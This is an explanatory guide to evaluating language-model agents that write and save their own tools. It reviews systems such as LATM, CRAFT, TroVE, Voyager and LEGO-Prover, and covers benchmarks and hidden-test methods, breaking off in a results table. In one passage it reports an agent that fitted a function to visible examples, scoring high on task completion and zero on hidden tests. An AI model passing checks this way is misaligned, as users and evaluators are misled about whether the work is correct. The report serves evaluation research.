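# How to evaluate language-model agents that create their own tools

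## What a tool-creating agent does and what an evaluation must establish

A tool-creating agent uses a large language model to write functions for itself, which it saves for later tasks. Developers often report that the saved functions make the agent more accurate or cheaper to run. Evaluators must establish whether the functions work and whether they caused the improvement, or whether it came from something else that changed at the same time.

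A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, feeds it prompts, runs the code or commands it writes, and returns the results, so that the model can choose each step based on the result of the last. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the model as a reasoning core to which designers add planning, memory and the ability to act.

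An agent acts by calling tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function that gives access to a program outside the model. The model writes the call and its inputs. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather, and the model begins a sentence and writes the call `check_weather()`. A server runs the call and returns "sunny", and the model finishes the sentence with that word. People usually supply tools in advance, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. The model can choose among these fixed tools but cannot add to them.

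A created tool is one whose code the model wrote itself. Here is an invented one, for an agent that works with spreadsheets:

```python
def total_for_month(rows, month):
    """Add up the amounts in one month, given as 2025-03.
    Dates look like 2025-03-14, amounts like 1,200.50."""
    total = 0.0
    for row in rows:
        if row["date"].startswith(month) and row["amount"] != "":
            total += float(row["amount"].replace(",", ""))
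    return total
```

The tool returns the total for March 2025 when given the rows of a sheet and the text "2025-03". Nothing in it refers to a particular sheet or month, so the agent could call it again for another question.

Terms vary in the literature. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic skills, reserves "tool" for single operations with fixed interfaces and uses "skill" for executable procedures that an agent can reuse. Papers on mathematics use the terms "lemma" or "toolbox". The difference matters little for evaluation because a skill saved as code still has a name, inputs and an output, and the same questions apply to it.

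### The cycle from proposal to call

Most tool-creating agents propose a function, test it, save it, retrieve it and call it, though the details vary. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, around this cycle. In its version, an agent given a new task first lists its saved functions and tries one that seems to match. If none fits, or the attempt fails, it solves the task step by step with the fixed tools and records the sequence of calls that worked. The model then proposes a function by rewriting that sequence as code and turning the particulars, such as the name of one repository, into inputs.

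The harness then tests the function by checking that the code is valid Python and running it. It also rejects a function if more than half of its output fields read "Unknown", "None" or 0. This catches code that crashes or returns blanks, but a function that fills every field with a wrong number passes. The domain limits how strict the test can be. A system that writes mathematical lemmas can have a proof checker verify each one, whereas a system that answers word problems without an answer key can do little more than compare several of the model's answers.

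A function that passes goes into the tool library, where the agent keeps its created tools for later tasks. Retrieval is easy while the library is small, since the harness can put every description into the prompt. With hundreds of tools, a search step must first produce a shortlist, and the model must still recognise that a function on the list suits the task. This step fails surprisingly often. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna mature libraries written by people, with a short instruction to use them and write little code. The model never opened the library in 24% of trials.

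In the last step, the model calls the tool by supplying the inputs, and the harness runs the code. The model that calls a tool (the tool user) may be the same as the model that wrote it (the tool maker), though some designs have an expensive model write the tools and a cheap one call them.

### An invented example, and how evaluators compare systems

A hypothetical agent answers 60 questions about spreadsheets, one after another, such as how much the Leeds branch spent in March. It saves 12 functions along the way, including `total_for_month`, and gets 48 questions right. The same model gets 42 right when asked each question once without a library. The developers could truthfully report the library and a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. These results alone don't establish that the library caused the rise, though most readers would infer that it did.

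The two runs differ in more than the library. The agent made extra calls to the model to write, test and repair its functions, and it received error messages along the way. A second look at a hard question can help with or without a library. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because language models sample their answers, and the plain model would probably not get exactly 42 right if asked the same questions again.

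To tell such explanations apart, evaluators first decide which tasks count toward the score. A held-out task is one that the evaluator keeps back while the agent makes its tools and then uses only to score the whole agent. Without held-out tasks, a function can earn credit for the question it was written to answer, even if all it does is return that question's answer, 4,310.50. The invented agent has no held-out tasks because it writes its functions while answering the same 60 questions that determine its score. A hidden test measures a single function, using an input with a known right output that the tool maker never sees.

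Then there is the baseline, the system with which the evaluator compares the agent. In the invented example it is the plain model asked once. How much the choice matters is clear from Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. TroVE is a system that saves Python functions while it works through competition mathematics problems. Its developers had reported that it solved 20% of them, against 12% for the same model without a library. But TroVE draws 15 candidate programs for each problem and picks the most common answer. When Sesterhenn and colleagues let the plain model draw 15 candidates as well, it solved 24%. They also repaired a fault in the way TroVE chose its final answer, which brought TroVE to 25%, and the remaining lead of one point was not statistically significant. A plain model that gets as many tokens, or as much money,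 as the tool-making system spends is an equal-compute baseline. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and in which providers usually charge.)

An ablation removes one part of a system and leaves the rest running, to see what that part contributed. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) switched off the mode in which TroVE could import its saved functions but kept all 15 attempts per problem. Accuracy on the number-theory problems rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. If they had also removed the extra attempts, accuracy might well have fallen, and the library would have seemed to be helping. They recommend that ablations of such systems change as little as possible, and judge that TroVE's original ablation removed too much at once.

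### Six claims inside one accuracy figure

Accuracy is still what most studies report. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that work with executable tools mostly scores task completion, and that only one study had measured reusability, by the size of the library. The trouble with accuracy on its own, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues argued in 2024, is that a strong model can ignore a useless library and still answer correctly, while a weak model can fail with an excellent one. The statement that created tools improved an agent contains at least six claims:

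- The tool is correct: it returns the right output for the inputs its description covers.
- It is general: it also works in tasks other than the one it was made for.
- It is reused: the agent calls it, or copies from it, in later tasks.
- It caused the gain: with the tool gone and everything else unchanged, the agent would score lower.
- It was worth building: what it adds or saves exceeds the cost of writing, testing and keeping it.
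- It embodies a new decomposition, meaning a way of breaking a family of problems into separately solvable parts that the model did not simply take over from existing code.

A right answer does not even show that the agent's tool is correct. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe an agent running on a Claude Sonnet model that wrote a function, `decode_abr_format`, to read a proprietary binary format. That session ended with a task-completion score of 0.95, but the function scored zero for correctness on hidden tests of the same capability. The model had fitted the function to the examples it had, and the tasks that counted towards the score were evidently similar to those examples.

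A correct tool can still be too narrow to serve a second task. LEGO-Prover, a system for formal mathematics, saves lemmas that the proof assistant Isabelle has verified, so they are almost certainly correct. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined 189 successful proofs that the system produced with the model GPT-4o-mini. Thirteen of them contained a saved lemma word for word, and no lemma appeared that way in two proofs. A looser measure, which also counts lemmas that the model had partly rewritten, likewise showed use in single proofs but no sign of use across several. The paper concludes that the lemmas are too specific. That inference is reasonable but indirect, since a general lemma would produce the same result if the retrieval step never offered it for a second problem. The limit of the invented `total_for_month` is easier to see. It is correct on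 the formats that its description names, but on a German sheet, where 1.200,50 means twelve hundred and a half, it deletes the comma and adds 1.2005 to the total, with no error message.

A created tool is trivial if it only wraps an operation the model could write in one line. A library can fill up with trivial tools even if every one is correct and general. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on 3,201 test questions, its final libraries held 15 functions, and only `is_prime` and `is_perfect_square` were reused in correct solutions, three times in total. One likely reason is that a model doesn't need to retrieve such simple code. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that Python's standard libraries already covered most of what the questions had in common.

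Using a tool often does not necessarily improve accuracy. In the main experiment of Orlanski and colleagues, an agent wrote a library from a specification that listed the required capabilities but left the design open. Three other models then wrote programs with it, under instructions to use it as much as possible. They used the libraries, though less fully than they could have. Their programs passed between 84.1% and 86.6% of the tests, depending on which agent had written the library, compared with 86.4% without a library. The benchmark left limited room for improvement because Orlanski and colleagues had selected problems that a model can solve without a library. Still, the results show that frequent calls in a log are poor evidence of a gain in correctness.

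A tool can also produce right answers and still not be worth building. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) lets an agent keep at most three tools over a stream of 60 number problems from eight families. Three of the families appear roughly 13 to 23 times each, and the other five appear one to six times each. The models can solve almost none of these problems without a script, so a working script is clearly the cause of the right answers that follow from it. But an agent that uses one of its three places for a family that appears twice loses the chance to keep a tool for a family that appears about 17 times. Whether a tool was worth building therefore depends on how often the same kind of task comes back, which the agent does not know when it starts.

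The six claims do not each depend on the one before, and this one can hold even when accuracy barely changes. Chen and colleagues found that saved functions cut GPT-5.2's average token use from 1.23 million to 0.26 million per task, while the number of tasks it solved rose only from 109 to 114 out of 126. The token averages cover only tasks that the model solved both with and without saved functions, and Chen and colleagues deliberately built repetition into the tasks, so the saving is probably near the high end of what an agent would achieve elsewhere.

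Finally, a useful tool may contain nothing new. Orlanski and colleagues scored libraries on the correctness and simplicity of the programs that other models wrote with them. Claude Opus 5.5's libraries scored 48.9, compared with 46.6 for established human-written libraries and 34.4 for no library. Someone who wants simple programs would have reason to pay for these libraries, although each program cost about 17 cents to write with them and about 10 cents without a library. Yet in 11 of the 15 design tasks, the agents reproduced the abstractions of the human-written library. When asked for a package in the Rust language that reads command-line options, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both rebuilt the design of clap, the existing Rust library for that purpose. They worked offline without access to such a library, so they presumably knew the design from training.

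## How the main tool-making systems work and how their authors scored them

An evaluator needs to know when a system writes its tools, how it checks them and whether it keeps them, because these choices determine which explanations of a higher score are possible. Seven systems from 2023 and 2024 established designs that researchers still use for comparison. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, compares its own system with CRAFT and TroVE, two of the seven. The models behind these systems are long out of date, so the scores now matter less than how the developers obtained them.

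Voyager, TroVE and LEGO-Prover add to their libraries as they work, like the hypothetical spreadsheet agent. LATM, CRAFT and AgentOptimizer finish their tools beforehand, using separate examples. CREATOR writes a new tool for every problem and normally does not keep it.

### Tools made before the scored tasks

LATM ("LLMs As Tool Makers") writes one Python function for each type of task and has a cheaper model call it. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests it on six types of task, such as sorting words, finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and working out the order of five objects from clues. GPT-4, the tool maker, receives three solved examples of each type and writes a function that solves them. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again.

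GPT-4 then turns three more solved examples into unit tests, which check that the function returns the expected output. For each test, it must translate the question into a function call with the right inputs. If a test fails, GPT-4 is allowed to fix the call but not the function. Finally, it puts the function and the example calls into one prompt. The tool user, GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives this prompt with every new question and only has to fill in the inputs.

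The tests in the middle step corrected few mistakes. Error messages led to a successful repair twice in 60 attempts at making a tool, and Cai and colleagues describe the step as mainly a source of examples of how to call the tool. A tool that passes has worked on six examples, all of which the model that made it had already seen.

The tools still made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more accurate. On 240 test questions per puzzle type, its accuracy rose from 59.2% to 98.3% at sorting words, from 66.4% to 79.7% at ordering objects, and from 61.6% to 99.6% at tracking objects that people swap among themselves. The last score was about as good as GPT-4's. The tools helped GPT-4 less because it was already strong on several of the puzzles. Its accuracy at ordering objects fell slightly, from 88.8% to 86.6%.

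It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from saving a tool. For four of the puzzle types, the baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the other two, the baseline model answered directly after seeing a few examples, and these showed the largest gains. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 18.9% to 100% at scheduling meetings, and from 0% to 100% at finding a number from its remainders. None of the baselines could run code. A model that wrote and ran a new program for each question would have been a closer comparison, since a program sorts words reliably whether or not it is saved.

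Cai and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that GPT-3.5 Turbo merely benefited from seeing GPT-4's work. When they gave it GPT-4's reasoning in words instead of functions, it scored 36.8% at ordering objects and 63.2% at tracking them, far below its scores with the functions.

They also found that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same tool, 87.5% to 92.2%, on a puzzle that asks for the brackets that complete an unfinished sequence. GPT-4 scored lower because it sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the sequence to the tool, which then returned a wrong answer. An evaluator could easily blame the tool's code for this failure, although the code was correct.

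The case for LATM rests on cost as much as accuracy. Let *c* be the price of one call to the cheap model and *C* the price of one call to the expensive model, which was more than 15 times higher at the time. Answering *n* questions with the expensive model costs about *nC*. With LATM the expensive model works only at the start, and the total comes to about *nc + C*. Cai and colleagues write these costs as O(*nC*) and O(*nc + C*), a notation that leaves out constant factors such as the number of calls needed to make the tool. If that number is *k*, LATM is cheaper once

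*n* > *kC* / (*C* − *c*).

With *C* = 15*c* and, say, *k* = 4, LATM's total cost would fall below the expensive model's by the fifth question and be about a twelfth of it over 240 questions. This assumes that all calls to a model are equally long, which they are not, and the results table gives the costs only as formulas.

The saving also depends on having many questions of one type. Suppose each of the invented spreadsheet agent's 12 functions corresponds to a different type of question. Its 60 questions then include five of each type on average, fewer than the six solved examples LATM uses to make and test one tool. Failed attempts also add to the cost. GPT-4 produced a tool that passed its tests in all five attempts for three of the puzzle types, but in only three or four of five for the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed every time on those harder types, mostly because its functions worked only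 on the examples it had seen.

In real use, different types of question arrive mixed together, so Cai and colleagues added a dispatcher, another cheap model that either picks a saved tool for a question or indicates that none fits. In that case, a strong model or a person answers, and the system stores such questions until it has enough to make a new tool. The dispatcher picked the right tool about 95% of the time and correctly identified whether a question needed a new one about 96% of the time. However, this is an easy test of retrieval because the six puzzle types look nothing like each other.

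*CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds hundreds of tools for a whole domain. The researchers made toolsets for questions about images, questions about tables, and mathematics, starting from training problems with known answers. To get variety, the harness repeatedly picked the 100 problems least similar to those already chosen. GPT-4 wrote a program for each problem, and the harness threw out any that gave a wrong answer. The system then turned the remaining programs into general functions, checked them and removed duplicates.

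For a new question, the model writes a likely name and description for a helpful tool. The harness then searches for saved tools that match the question, the name and the description, and puts their code into the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the smallest number of actors in any film, using a table with an empty row. A function written on the spot crashed on the empty row, but CRAFT found a saved function for tables of this layout and returned the right answer, 22. This is the benefit a tool library is meant to provide, but a single example that the developers chose is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

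Yuan and colleagues reported an average relative improvement of 43.16% in F1 over the best baselines on the image questions. F1 falls when an answer leaves out something right or includes something wrong. A relative improvement of this size would raise a score of 30 by about 13 points, to about 43. They also found that performance kept rising as they added tools. This is more direct evidence about the toolset than a comparison with another system, because the rest of the agent can stay the same. Building the toolsets cost about $2,500.

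AgentOptimizer repeatedly revises an agent's tools against a training set. *Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the agent's functions like a model's weights, as the part that training adjusts. The agent starts with a Python interpreter as its only function and attempts every training problem. AgentOptimizer, a prompted GPT-4, then receives the record of these attempts and adds, revises or removes one function at a time until it chooses to stop. The agent attempts the training problems again with the changed functions. If it does worse, the harness restores the old functions and shows GPT-4 the failed version in the next round. Training stops early after several rounds without improvement.

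The scored questions were separate from the training questions, and the baseline was the same agent with Python but without the trained functions. Because the baseline could also run code, this comparison is fairer than LATM's. On GAIA, a mixed set of real-world questions, the functions raised the score of an agent built on GPT-4 from 16% to 23%. A second agent, which used the ReAct design of alternating written reasoning with actions, improved from 12% to 18%. On TabMWP, which contains word problems about small tables, the first agent rose from 51% to 56% and the second from 59% to 70%. Across seven branches of MATH, a set of competition problems, they gained an average of 4.5 and 3.2 points respectively, although both lost about a point in algebra.

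These test sets were small because OpenAI's models were expensive. GAIA and TabMWP had 100 test questions each, and each branch of MATH had 80, so the GPT-4 agent's gain on GAIA was seven questions. Chance could account for much of that. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the training procedure one at a time. For example, when they removed the part that restores old functions and stops training early, accuracy in number theory fell from 67.5% to 63.8%. Such experiments help a developer choose a training procedure, but they don't measure how often the agent called the resulting functions.

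### A new tool for every problem

*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) aims to separate abstract reasoning about a kind of problem from concrete reasoning about its details. For example, given a problem that involves three equations, ChatGPT first writes and describes a function that solves any system of three equations in three unknowns. In response to a separate prompt, it writes code that calls the function with the problem's numbers and uses the result. The harness runs the function and the call together. If there is an error, the harness sends ChatGPT the message, and ChatGPT may correct either part.

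The most informative baseline was program-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes an ordinary program for each question. CREATOR scored 59.7% on MATH and 94.7% on TabMWP, compared with 53.9% and 87.3% for this baseline. Qian and colleagues gave both methods the same chance to correct errors, so running code and seeing error messages cannot explain the difference. They also tested a version in which ChatGPT writes the function and the call in one step, which scored 57.2% on MATH and 93.5% on TabMWP. More than half of the gain on MATH, and most of it on TabMWP, therefore did not require separating the two steps.

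These results suggest that writing a general function can help a model solve the problem it is working on. If so, a system with a library could benefit from writing functions even if it never reused them. The results don't show whether a library helps, since every problem had its own tool.

Ordinary benchmarks don't require new tools, so Qian and colleagues built the Creation Challenge, a set of about 2,000 questions that existing tools and code packages handle poorly. They made a starting set and had an older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003, expand it. Each entry contains a question, a standard tool that solves it, a call to that tool and the answer.

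ChatGPT reached the headline result on this set, about 75%, with hints that described the purpose, inputs and outputs of the standard tool. The program-of-thought baseline scored 62.0% without such hints, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Without hints, CREATOR scored 63.8%, 1.8 points above the baseline, and the version that writes the function and its call together scored 64.5%. Creating tools without hints therefore brought little advantage, even on a benchmark designed to show the need for created tools. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in deciding what the function should do, which the hints described.

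In a smaller experiment, Qian and colleagues did test whether a tool made for one question helps with others. They assembled 100 groups of three questions that share a method but differ in setting, such as three business problems that all require calculating profit. ChatGPT got 63.0% right when it made a separate tool for each question, and 78.3% when the researchers gave it a correct tool from one question to use on the others. Accuracy rose in 39 groups and fell in two. The researchers knew which tools were correct and which questions belonged together, so the result is closer to an upper limit for a working library than to what an agent would achieve by itself.

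### Libraries that grow while the agent works

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into better equipment. GPT-4 proposes goals suited to what the agent can already do and writes a program to reach each one. The game and the code interpreter return messages, for example that the agent needs two more planks. GPT-4, under a separate prompt, then judges whether the agent has reached the goal. If it has, the system stores the program in a skill library under a short description. If not, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four unsuccessful rounds it moves on to another goal. For each new goal, the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and new programs can call old ones.

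The judge is a language model and makes mistakes. For example, it sometimes failed to recognise the agent's spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues adapted to the game. Those agents lacked both a skill library and Voyager's way of choosing goals, so the difference reflects the whole system rather than the library alone. Choosing goals at random cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the judge cut it by 73%. Without the library, the agent kept pace with the full system at first but levelled off later.

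The best evidence for the library comes from four goals the agent had not seen before, such as crafting a compass. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, placed it in a new world and gave it three attempts at each goal. With the library, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the goal. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and needed 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mainly made it faster. The researchers also gave the library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that had failed all 12 attempts on its own. With the library, AutoGPT succeeded in four.

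Giving one agent's library to another agent is a valuable test, because the second agent has none of the other features that helped the first. But three attempts per goal are very few, and the number of prompting rounds is only a rough measure of compute, since a prompt that includes five retrieved programs is longer than one without them.

TroVE has neither a game to report success nor an answer key, so it relies on agreement among its own answers. For each question, the model works in three modes:

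- In skip mode, it writes a program using only the basic functions it started with.
- In create mode, it writes a new function and a program that uses it.
- In import mode, it writes a program that uses a function from the library.

The model generates *k* candidates in each mode, and TroVE uses *k* = 5, which gives 15 candidates per question. The harness discards programs that crash, then picks the most common answer from the rest. If several programs give that answer, it chooses the one with the fewest operations and adds any new function in that program to the library. If most candidates contain the same mistake, the harness picks the wrong answer and may save the faulty function that produced it.

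Every 200 questions, the harness deletes functions with fewer than ½ log₁₀ *n* uses, where *n* is the number of questions so far. For the first 10,000 questions, a function needs only two uses to survive. This rule keeps the library small, but two uses in thousands of questions is weak evidence that a function is reusable.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* lists three model calls per problem for TroVE, one for each mode, and two for CRAFT. Counting candidate answers instead gives 15 per problem for TroVE, because each mode produces five.

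Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024) tested *TroVE* mainly with Code Llama 7B, a small open model, on 11 sets of questions about mathematics, tables and images. They compared it with two baselines. In the first, the plain model wrote programs with basic functions. In the second, the model wrote a new function for every question, as CREATOR does, and reused none of them across questions. On the 5,376 test questions of TabMWP, the plain model scored 43%, the function-per-question baseline 36% and TroVE 47%. A gain quoted as "36% to 47%" therefore compares TroVE with the weaker baseline, while the gain over the plain model is 4 points.

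All of these figures come from the best of five runs, chosen by its score on the test questions. Picking the best run raises every method's score, especially where results vary most between runs. Sesterhenn and colleagues later re-tested the mathematics results with equal compute.

Wang, Neubig and Fried also measured library size and how easily people could check the programs. On TabMWP, TroVE ended with a library of 10 functions, while the function-per-question baseline produced 3,175. They then asked six people to judge whether answers to 100 table questions were correct. With TroVE's programs, people judged 87% of the answers correctly and took 17.5 seconds on average, compared with 77% and 25.5 seconds for the plain model's programs. With programs that used unshared functions, they judged 88% correctly but took 30.7 seconds. Created tools may therefore be worth having because they help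 people check the code, even if the model gets no more answers right.

LEGO-Prover's tools are Isabelle-verified lemmas, small proved statements that a longer proof can use. In the design that *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes, two parts share the library:

- The prover starts from a proof in ordinary language. ChatGPT breaks it into steps and proposes lemmas that would help. The harness retrieves similar lemmas from the library, and ChatGPT writes a complete proof for Isabelle to check. Verified lemmas enter the library, and the statements of failed ones go onto a list of requests.
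- The evolver works through that list and tries to prove the requested lemmas. It also rewrites stored lemmas to make them more general, for instance by turning a fixed number into a variable. Isabelle checks the results, and the harness rejects near-copies.

By the end of the run, the library held 22,532 lemmas, about nine in ten of which came from the evolver. The evolver used the formal statements of the benchmark's problems as a guide to which lemmas might be useful. It did not have formal proofs of those problems, but they were not held-out tasks because the system used their statements when writing its tools.

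The benchmark, miniF2F, has 488 mathematics problems, mostly at competition level, split equally between validation and test sets. LEGO-Prover proved 50.0% of the test problems, with 100 attempts at each. Earlier, Subgoal-Learning had reached 45.5% and Draft, Sketch and Prove had reached 39.3%. Subgoal-Learning is the closer comparison because it and LEGO-Prover both use ChatGPT, and the LEGO-Prover paper bases its headline claim on it. Draft, Sketch and Prove used Codex, an older OpenAI model, so the gain over its score would mix the effect of LEGO-Prover's design with that of a newer model.

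Even the smaller gain depended on proofs that people had written in ordinary language. With proofs written by GPT-4 instead, LEGO-Prover scored 45.5% on the test set, the same as Subgoal-Learning.

LEGO-Prover tested the effect of its library on the validation set, with 50 attempts per problem. It proved 50.4% of the problems with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of eight problems out of 244. The version without the library also lacked the evolver, which ran eight processes for every three of the prover's. The two versions therefore differed in how much they used the model as well as in whether they had a library.

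They also examined the proofs, which few developers did at the time. Of the 135 validation problems that the system proved, 24% had proofs that involved a retrieved lemma. About half of these proofs copied the lemma, and the others contained a new lemma modelled on it. This shows that the system used saved lemmas in its proofs, but not that it used any lemma in a second problem. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues later studied that question.

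### What the original evaluations measured

The main evidence for all seven systems was final accuracy or, for Voyager, progress in the game. The table lists what else the developers measured and an important question each evaluation left open.

| System | When it makes tools | Measured besides the final score | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATM | Before use, one per task type | How often tool-making succeeds; whether the dispatcher picks the right tool | Gain over a model that writes fresh code for each question |
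| CRAFT | Before use, from training problems | Effect of toolset size and of each component; complexity of the code | How often different problems use the same tool |
| AgentOptimizer | Before use, in rounds of training | Effect of each part of the training procedure | Gain over spending the same amount on extra attempts |
| CREATOR | During each problem | Effect of separating function and call; use of correct tools in related problems | Whether the model could find the right saved tool by itself |
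| Voyager | While playing | Speed with and without the library; benefit to another agent | Total tokens, including those spent on building the library |
| TroVE | While answering | Library size; length of programs; human checking time | Gain over a plain model with as many candidates |
| LEGO-Prover | While proving | Share of proofs that involve a retrieved lemma | Whether any lemma helps with a second problem |

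The scores can't be used to rank the systems, even where the papers name the same benchmark. Wang, Neubig and Fried compared TroVE with earlier systems by running TroVE on GPT-4 and taking the other scores from the CRAFT paper. On TabMWP, TroVE scored 92%, CRAFT 88%, CREATOR 81% and LATM 9%. LATM probably scored so low because it makes one function per task type, which is unlikely to cover such varied questions.

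CREATOR's own developers had reported 94.7% on TabMWP with ChatGPT, which would put it ahead of TroVE. They had scored only questions with numerical answers, about 80% of the total across TabMWP and MATH, and that may explain part of the gap. Finding out which system is better at these questions would take a new experiment that runs both on the same model and the same questions.

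## Testing whether a created tool is correct

The most direct way to find out whether a created tool is correct is to call it and compare its output with a known right answer. A full check has five steps:

1. Start the tool and see whether it loads.
2. Compare its interface, meaning its name and inputs, with what the tasks need.
3. Run hidden tests on ordinary inputs.
4. Run hidden tests on boundary inputs, which are unusual but legitimate, and on invalid inputs, which the tool should reject.
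5. Give the tool to a fixed agent and see how many tasks the agent finishes.

Checking that a tool starts before testing its logic helps to locate a fault. A tool that never starts also fails every later test, and an evaluator who looked only at those tests might blame the tool's logic.

In the invented spreadsheet example, all 12 functions pass the tests that the agent wrote for them. Nine pass hidden tests on ordinary inputs, and six of those also pass the tests on boundary and invalid inputs. The developers could report that 100%, 75% or 50% of their tools work, depending on which tests they count.

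In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that covers all five steps. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program, called a server, to list its tools and run them for a language model. They collected public MCP servers from the web and kept 86, with 508 tools in total for purposes such as file management, weather forecasts and finance. They removed servers that needed outside credentials, so the benchmark doesn't cover tools that log in to other services. The benchmark has 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests, which three reviewers checked over two weeks.

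The model receives a description of what a server should do, without the names or inputs of its tools. It must design the interface and then write the code. Xia and colleagues write this as

P(*s*, *e* | *x*) = P(*s* | *x*) · P(*e* | *s*),

where *x* is the description, *s* the interface and *e* the code. The first factor is the probability that the model designs a certain interface given the description. The second is the probability that it writes certain code given that interface. Strictly, the second factor should depend on *x* as well. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the interface contains everything the programmer needs to know. If the description asks for monthly totals and the interface has no input for the month, good code can't repair the omission.

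The split allows two experiments. In one, the model writes code for the original server's interface, so any failure must come from the code. In the other, it writes code for the interface it designed itself, so a failure may come from the interface or the code. But the main results table has only one set of scores for each model and way of working, so it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from bad interfaces.

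### Loading the tool

Xia and colleagues try to start each server three times and record how often it launches and responds within a time limit. A server that succeeds twice scores two-thirds. Repeating the launch catches servers that work only some of the time.

They also check whether the server returns a list of tools in a valid format. By their definition, only a running server can return this list, but Claude Haiku 3.5, writing its servers in a single pass, scored 0.744 on this check and only 0.012 on whether the server starts. They presumably checked the list as the model had written it, without launching the server. A valid list is therefore poor evidence that a tool loads.

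Loading is harder when a tool depends on other people's software. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, an agent that turns the code behind a research paper into a tool. One of its tasks is to train a model that predicts a biomarker from images of tissue. ToolMaker receives a one-sentence description, the address of the code repository and one example of each input. It first installs the software in an isolated container and records every command that changes the container, so that anyone can rebuild the same environment. It then writes the tool as a Python function.

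Wölflein and colleagues compared ToolMaker with OpenHands, a general software-engineering agent, on 15 such tasks. OpenHands failed at installation in seven of them, so its functions never ran. Without checking separately whether a tool loads, an evaluator would count these as seven incorrect tools, although the failures give no information about the quality of the functions.

### Comparing interfaces

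A tool may start and still be useless because it lacks an input that the tasks require. *DeltaMCP* (Pujara et al., 2026) reports this problem in MCP tools regenerated after changes to the service behind them. Pujara et al. checked whether the code compiled, whether an agent could run the tools, and whether the tools matched the service's new specification. AutoMCP, the older method in their comparison, rewrites every tool after each change and sometimes lost parameters or got them wrong.

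Xia and colleagues score interfaces with a measure called Schema-F1. They turn each tool's name and inputs into a line of text, which a small language model converts into a list of numbers (an embedding). Tools with similar names and inputs get similar embeddings. The harness then pairs the new tools with the original server's tools (the reference tools) to maximize the total similarity. A pair counts as a match if its similarity reaches a threshold.

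Suppose a reference server for spreadsheets has three tools and a model proposes four. The similarities here are invented:

| Proposed tool | `total_for_month(rows, month)` | `largest_amount(rows)` | `list_branches(rows)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `monthly_total(rows, month)` | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| `max_amount(rows)` | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| `branch_report(rows, branch)` | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| `save_chart(rows, file)` | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

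The best pairing takes 0.92, 0.86 and 0.66, and leaves `save_chart` without a partner. With a threshold of 0.8, two pairs match. Precision, the share of proposed tools that match, is 2/4. Recall, the share of reference tools that the model matched, is 2/3. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 + 2/3) ≈ 0.57.

With a threshold of 0.6, `branch_report` would also count as a match and F1 would rise to about 0.86. Xia and colleagues don't report their threshold, which makes their scores hard to reproduce or compare with anyone else's.

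Schema-F1 can also match tools that behave differently or penalize a design that works. `total_for_month` and `total_for_year` look alike as text but return different results. A model that combines two reference tools into one loses recall even if the combined tool does everything the tasks need. The score is more useful for finding missing tools and inputs than for deciding which of two complete designs is better.

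When a new tool has to work with existing software, an evaluator can test the interface between them directly. *MCPGen* (2026) gives the model a project with one tool missing and evaluates whether the new tool fits the data formats and dependencies of the rest of the project.

### Hidden tests on ordinary inputs

An agent's own tests tend to repeat its misunderstandings. If the agent mistakenly adds refunds to a total instead of subtracting them, it will make the same error in both the function and the expected answer, and the test will pass. Hidden tests avoid this because the evaluator supplies the expected answers.

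ToolMaker shows that a language model's judgment of a tool can differ from the results of hidden tests. After writing a function, the agent runs it on the example inputs, and a language model judges whether the output looks plausible. If it doesn't, the agent diagnoses the problem and rewrites the code. In the published procedure, this loop ends only when the model judges the output plausible. ToolMaker returned a function for all 15 tasks, but only 12 of them were correct on hidden tests.

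The hidden tests belong to TM-Bench, the benchmark that Wölflein and colleagues made for this purpose. Each task has two or three hidden calls with new inputs, 42 in total, and 124 unit tests check the results. A tool counts as correct only if it passes all its tests. The strict rule matters, as these results show:

| System | Tests passed | Hidden calls correct | Tools correct |
|---|---|---|---|
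| ToolMaker | 116 of 124 (94%) | 37 of 42 (88%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
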